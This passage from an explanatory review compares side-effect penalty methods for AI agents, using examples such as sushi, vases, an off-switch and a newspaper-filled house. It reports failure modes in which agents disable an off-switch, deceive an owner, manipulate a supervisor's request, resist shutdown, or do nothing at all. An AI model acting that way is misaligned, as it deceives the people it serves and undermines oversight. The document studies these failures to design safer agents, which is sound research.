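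In the other example, a robot is vacuuming a playroom. The parents put the toys away in boxes last night but left a half-finished tower of bricks, and the children will come home before the robot finishes. The robot should go round the tower and let the children tip out the boxes. The verdicts below apply to the simplest version of each method, which doesn't distinguish the robot's changes from other people's.

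**Observed state.** Someone had to bring the newspapers into the house, and the woman has had twenty years to throw them out, so the method protects them and the letters. It may be right that she wanted them all, but it can't tell from the state of the house that she has changed her mind. In the playroom, the method protects the tower because someone must have stacked the bricks. But someone must also have put the toys in their boxes, so the method infers that they belong there in the afternoon as well as at night.

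**Order of events.** This method gives every item the maximum penalty, because things that go to the dump don't come back. The total is 5,000 for the newspapers and 12 for the letters, so doing the job gets more than 400 times the penalty of the mistake. In records of random behaviour, towers fall but never rise, and toys rarely return to their boxes, so the method protects the tower but penalises the children's mess. If the method instead learned from records of the children's own play, in which they built twenty towers and knocked down twenty, toppling a tower would get no penalty.

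**Possible uses.** If the method weights uses by how often they occur, the robot can throw out both the newspapers and the letters, because nobody has read either for years. In the playroom, toys on the floor are at least as usable as toys in boxes, so the method allows the mess. It also lets the robot flatten the tower, since each brick can still be used in every way it could before.

**Salience.** The piles fill the camera's view and hide the letters, so penalizing changes in a learned code discourages clearing the piles but not losing the letters. The code will probably include the tower because its bricks are bright, but toys all over the floor would change the image much more than losing the tower would.

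The typicality method favours clearing a kitchen full of newspapers, because such a kitchen is improbable under a model of ordinary houses. It throws out the letters along with the other old paper. It also favours putting away both a half-built tower and scattered toys, because they are less typical than a tidy room.

| Method | Clears the newspapers? | Keeps the letters? | Leaves the tower standing? | Lets the children make a mess? |
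|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of events | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible uses, by frequency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Salience | No | No | Yes | No |
| Typicality | Yes | No | No | No |

No method handles either job correctly. These conclusions come from reasoning about invented cases, and different training records would change several of them. Combining the methods would not obviously help, because every method in the table treats the letters and the newspapers alike, except that one happens to be visible and the other isn't. A language model might tell them apart, since people have written a lot about old family letters.

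### When a penalty makes an agent interfere

In a 2018 sushi test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took a dish off a conveyor belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone, and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. Adding a relative reachability or AUP penalty with the starting state as the baseline lowered the score to 0, because the penalty gave the agent a reason to keep a person from eating the dish.

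They compared three baselines and three measures of distance, including unreachability, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They also varied whether distant states counted for less (discounting) and whether relative reachability and AUP penalised gains as well as losses. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent avoided interference in the sushi test and offsetting in the vase test under every measure. The table shows the results that differed between measures. A "yes" means the agent left the sushi on the belt, kept the rescued vase off the belt, pushed a box only to where it could still be moved, or left its off-switch working, depending on the test.

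| Measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline | Box, all baselines | Off-switch, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
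| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, discounted, losses only | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| AUP, discounted, gains and losses | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability passed the sushi test by luck. Nothing the agent did could restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to touch the dish. Undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test when it counted only losses. The agent can put the vase back on the belt, so it isn't penalized for lifting the vase off and has nothing to offset.

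Penalising gains kept relative reachability and AUP agents from disabling the off-switch, but led them to put the rescued vase back on the belt. It can also discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing another job. The agent should capture the carbon dioxide, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

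Krakovna and colleagues later gave interference a formal definition. If the agent has no task, the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, should earn at least as much of the extra reward as any other policy. A two-state version of the sushi test shows how the reward for keeping future tasks possible can violate this. In state $x_0$ the sushi is on the belt, and in $x_1$ the person has eaten it. The agent can let the person eat or stop them, and the two possible future tasks, reaching $x_0$ and reaching $x_1$, are equally likely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value of the future tasks is

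$$\tfrac12(1 + 0.99) = 0.995 \text{ in } x_0, \qquad \tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.5 \text{ in } x_1.$$

The agent therefore does better by stopping the meal. With the inaction baseline, a future task counts only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing could also achieve it. That agent would be in $x_1$, where it is too late to save the sushi. Stopping the meal is now worth $\tfrac12(0 + 0.99) = 0.495$ and allowing it is worth 0.5, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline removes this incentive to interfere in any deterministic environment.

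The proof doesn't cover chance events. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should let the person eat if they come, but it should not destroy the sushi if they don't. It therefore has to compare the effects of its actions with what would have happened that day without them. In a simulation, it can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna didn't know how to do so in the real world.

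Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead, averaged over every outside disturbance. This should help with chaotic processes such as the weather, where any act eventually changes the details of everything. But it doesn't solve the sushi problem by itself, because on an average day the sushi stays on the belt. If a person walks in, keeping the dish from them may bring the outcome closer to that average.

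Whether the observed-state method also interferes probably depends on what the robot finds. Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere, since it uses the starting state as its baseline. But a robot that finds a pile of empty plates can infer that people come to the restaurant to eat, while one that finds a full dish nobody has touched for an hour may infer that people want the dish to stay full.

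Recent work has mostly kept the existing baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction for much the same reasons as earlier papers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance.

### When should an agent undo its own effects?

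Offsetting can defeat the purpose of a task, as when an agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt, but it can also prevent an accident, as when an agent closes the front door on its way to the shop. Two of the test cases for impact penalties collected by Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, show the same conflict.

In one example, a robot paints a car pink. The owner will notice and post about it online, which will change many computers and minds. None of this would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so an inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to finish the job and then trick the owner into not noticing the new colour. In the other example, a robot has built most of a nuclear power plant, which will soon start up without its safety features and release radiation. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, preventing the leak counts as a deviation because the leak would happen if the robot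 stopped work. The robot should prevent the leak, but it should not interfere with the effects of painting the car.

Lindner and colleagues propose, as a general rule, that an agent may undo effects of the steps it took towards its goal, such as an open door, but not consequences of reaching the goal, such as an unbroken vase. If the agent had a graph of causes and effects, it could find the goal in the graph and avoid undoing anything the goal leads to.

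This rule handles the vase, the door and the pink car correctly. But it seems to give the wrong answer for the power plant, because radiation from a running plant is downstream of the goal, and a graph of what follows from the goal doesn't show which effects people wanted. Filan raised a similar difficulty with Krakovna. A cure for cancer is valuable because people then live longer and do things with their lives, and nobody could list all those effects in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that such effects are hard to separate from side effects, and said an agent may need information about human preferences to do it.

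Krakovna and colleagues had suggested a simpler solution, rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, not just for lifting it off the belt. The original reward was badly designed. Krakovna recalled that in an early version of the test, the agent kept putting the vase back and lifting it off again to collect more reward, until the researchers changed the layout to prevent this.

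Lindner and colleagues object to a continuing reward for three reasons. The reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

Another of Filan's cases concerns changes that people have not asked for yet. An agent learns in the evening that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic the next day. An impact penalty may give the agent a reason to talk the supervisor into a smaller request. Filan thought that every published method, in its basic form, would fail this test, but became less sure about stepwise inaction after discussing it with a reader.

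### Making the penalty smaller or changing the baseline

Lowering $\lambda$, the simplest remedy, is enough for an omelette but not for the house full of newspapers. Suppose clearing the house earns the robot 1,000 and each discarded item has a penalty of $\lambda$. The robot will take the job only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.2. The penalty for losing all twelve letters is then at most about 2.4, so if searching for them takes effort worth 50, the robot will throw them out. It would search for them only if $\lambda$ were above about 4.2, but then it would refuse the job.

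A smaller penalty also fails in the sushi test. Both routes to the goal take equally long, so even a tiny penalty for departing from the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish.

Researchers disagree about how safely a designer can find a good $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does its job. In their tests, no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 ended the episode by reaching the goal. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers $\lambda$ in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The newspaper example supports the warning, since it has no good value of $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ also brings back a little human labelling, because somebody has to watch the agent and judge when it is behaving well, perhaps again for each new job.

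An inaction baseline works better for changes that other people make. The person can eat the sushi and the children can tip out their toys, because both would happen without the robot. But it doesn't help with the newspapers, which would stay where they are if the robot did nothing, and it brings back the problem of offsetting.

An inaction baseline requires only a model of what would happen by default and a definition of doing nothing, not a judgement of what is valuable, but researchers disagree about the definition. For Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline is whatever happens by default, however bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should be safe, so letting go of the wheel can't be the baseline for an agent that drives a car. Experts could write a safe policy for each job, but deciding what counts as safe would require more labelling than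 using the default does.

### Separating a person's tasks from standing conditions

The most promising remedy for the newspapers is Shah and colleagues' idea of comparing people, so that the robot keeps the standing conditions they share, such as not breaking vases, and drops each person's own tasks. Suppose a robot infers how much five households want to keep each kind of paper, with these invented results:

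| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 | Household 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old newspapers | 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Family letters | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the robot uses the medians as its standing conditions, it can clear the newspapers from household 1 but has to look for the letters. In the playroom, the parents' tidying and the children's building would both count as tasks. The shared conditions would include not breaking the toys, so the robot would allow the mess. It might also flatten the tower, since only the children want it.

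The same procedure removes everything that matters to only one household. If the woman in household 1 had not asked for help, a robot working in her house for some other reason would not protect her newspapers. The comparison also can't reveal a wish that leaves no trace in any household, such as the wish for breathable air.

In principle, this remedy needs no labels about what matters, though someone must still decide which households to compare and choose features that distinguish letters from newspapers. Some earlier methods learn a reward shared between several tasks, but they learn it from an expert's demonstrations, which are labels.

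### Combining rewards that conflict

An agent can remain uncertain when the evidence and its instructions disagree, instead of deciding which preferences to keep. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheaper ones. The choices are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. The reward based on her words weights an hour nine times as heavily as a dollar, and the reward based on her past choices does the reverse. If the assistant adds the two rewards, as RLSP does, it confidently books the $2 flight, which is not the best choice under either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it should keep every flight open as a possibility and ask her.

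Multiplying the two sources' probabilities, as in Bayes' rule, doesn't work well either. At least one source must rest on a mistaken assumption, so every possible reward is very improbable under one of them.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds a range of rewards between the two:

1. It picks a random proportion, such as 30% for one reward and 70% for the other.
2. It simulates many runs, each by an agent that pursues one of the two rewards, in roughly that proportion.
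3. It infers the single reward that would best explain all the runs together, as if one person had produced them.
4. It repeats these steps to get a collection of possible rewards.

Let $\mathcal F^\theta$ be the average total of each feature that an agent produces when it pursues reward $\theta$. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that every reward $\theta$ in the collection satisfies

$$\mathcal F^{\theta} = \alpha\,\mathcal F^{1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal F^{2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

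where 1 and 2 are the original rewards. It follows that an agent pursuing any reward in the collection does no worse, by the person's true preferences, than it would with the worse of the two originals. If both originals are bad, this doesn't guarantee much.

The agent then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big],$$

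where $r$ ranges over the collection. The penalty resembles AUP's but counts only losses, and it applies to the choice of each action, not to the whole plan. The agent can therefore start a job that will have large effects and stop just before a step that would rule out something the person may want.

The methods were tested in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. When one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast, the agent was supposed to make dough and stop. An agent that added the rewards always made toast, because the reward for toast was larger. MIRD and a variant called MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the larger reward determine what the agent made, but with both methods the agent sometimes did nothing.

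MIRD-IF also considers rewards that take the weight on each feature from either source. When each original reward strongly favoured a different dish and slightly favoured pasta, MIRD made dough, since neither reward would lead to pasta. MIRD-IF saved the flour in case the person wanted pasta. MIRD-IF is safer when both sources are partly wrong, but it gets less done.

In the newspaper example, the request is to clear the paper, but the observed state suggests keeping it. Moving the piles into the garage would be the equivalent of making dough, because it makes room in the kitchen without throwing anything away. If the robot had separate features for newspapers and letters, and the request mentioned only newspapers, MIRD-IF would also consider a reward for throwing out the newspapers and keeping the letters.

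The experiments don't show that this would work. Only one kitchen test used a reward that RLSP had inferred from the observed state. The kitchen already contained a cake, so RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes. The stated reward also favoured cakes, and nearly every way of combining the two rewards led the agent to make another cake. In the tests where the rewards conflicted, the researchers had written both by hand. Although MIRD needs no new labels, an agent that has stopped halfway still needs some way to find out what the person wants.

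### Asking the person

The obvious way is for the robot to ask the woman, who could tell it to throw out the newspapers and keep the letters. Her answers are labels, and how many the robot needs depends on its features. It needs two if it can tell letters from newspapers, but 5,012 if it has to ask about each item.

Unlabelled evidence can help an agent choose its questions. Shah and colleagues also tried a version of RLSP that samples many possible sets of weights instead of finding the single best one. They suggested that an agent could use it to identify features whose weights are clear but conflict with its instructions, and ask about those. They didn't pursue this version because it was slower and noisier. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent ask before acting when the impact penalty is high. They also describe a 2018 method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in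 which an agent asks its supervisor which features it may change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left the choice of questions to future work.

An agent can also make better use of the instructions it already has. *Inferring the Unspoken* points out that a person's past behaviour can show several habits, and that the current instruction determines which is relevant. A request to clear out newspapers should therefore count against the habit of keeping newspapers, but it is weak evidence about the habit of keeping letters.

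Asking works best when the robot knows something is in doubt. If the letters are hidden in the piles and the woman has forgotten about them, neither she nor the robot will bring them up. In a shared house, the robot also has to decide whom to ask, because the flatmates will give different answers about the window. Someone who is still learning what they like may give an answer that is wrong a month later.
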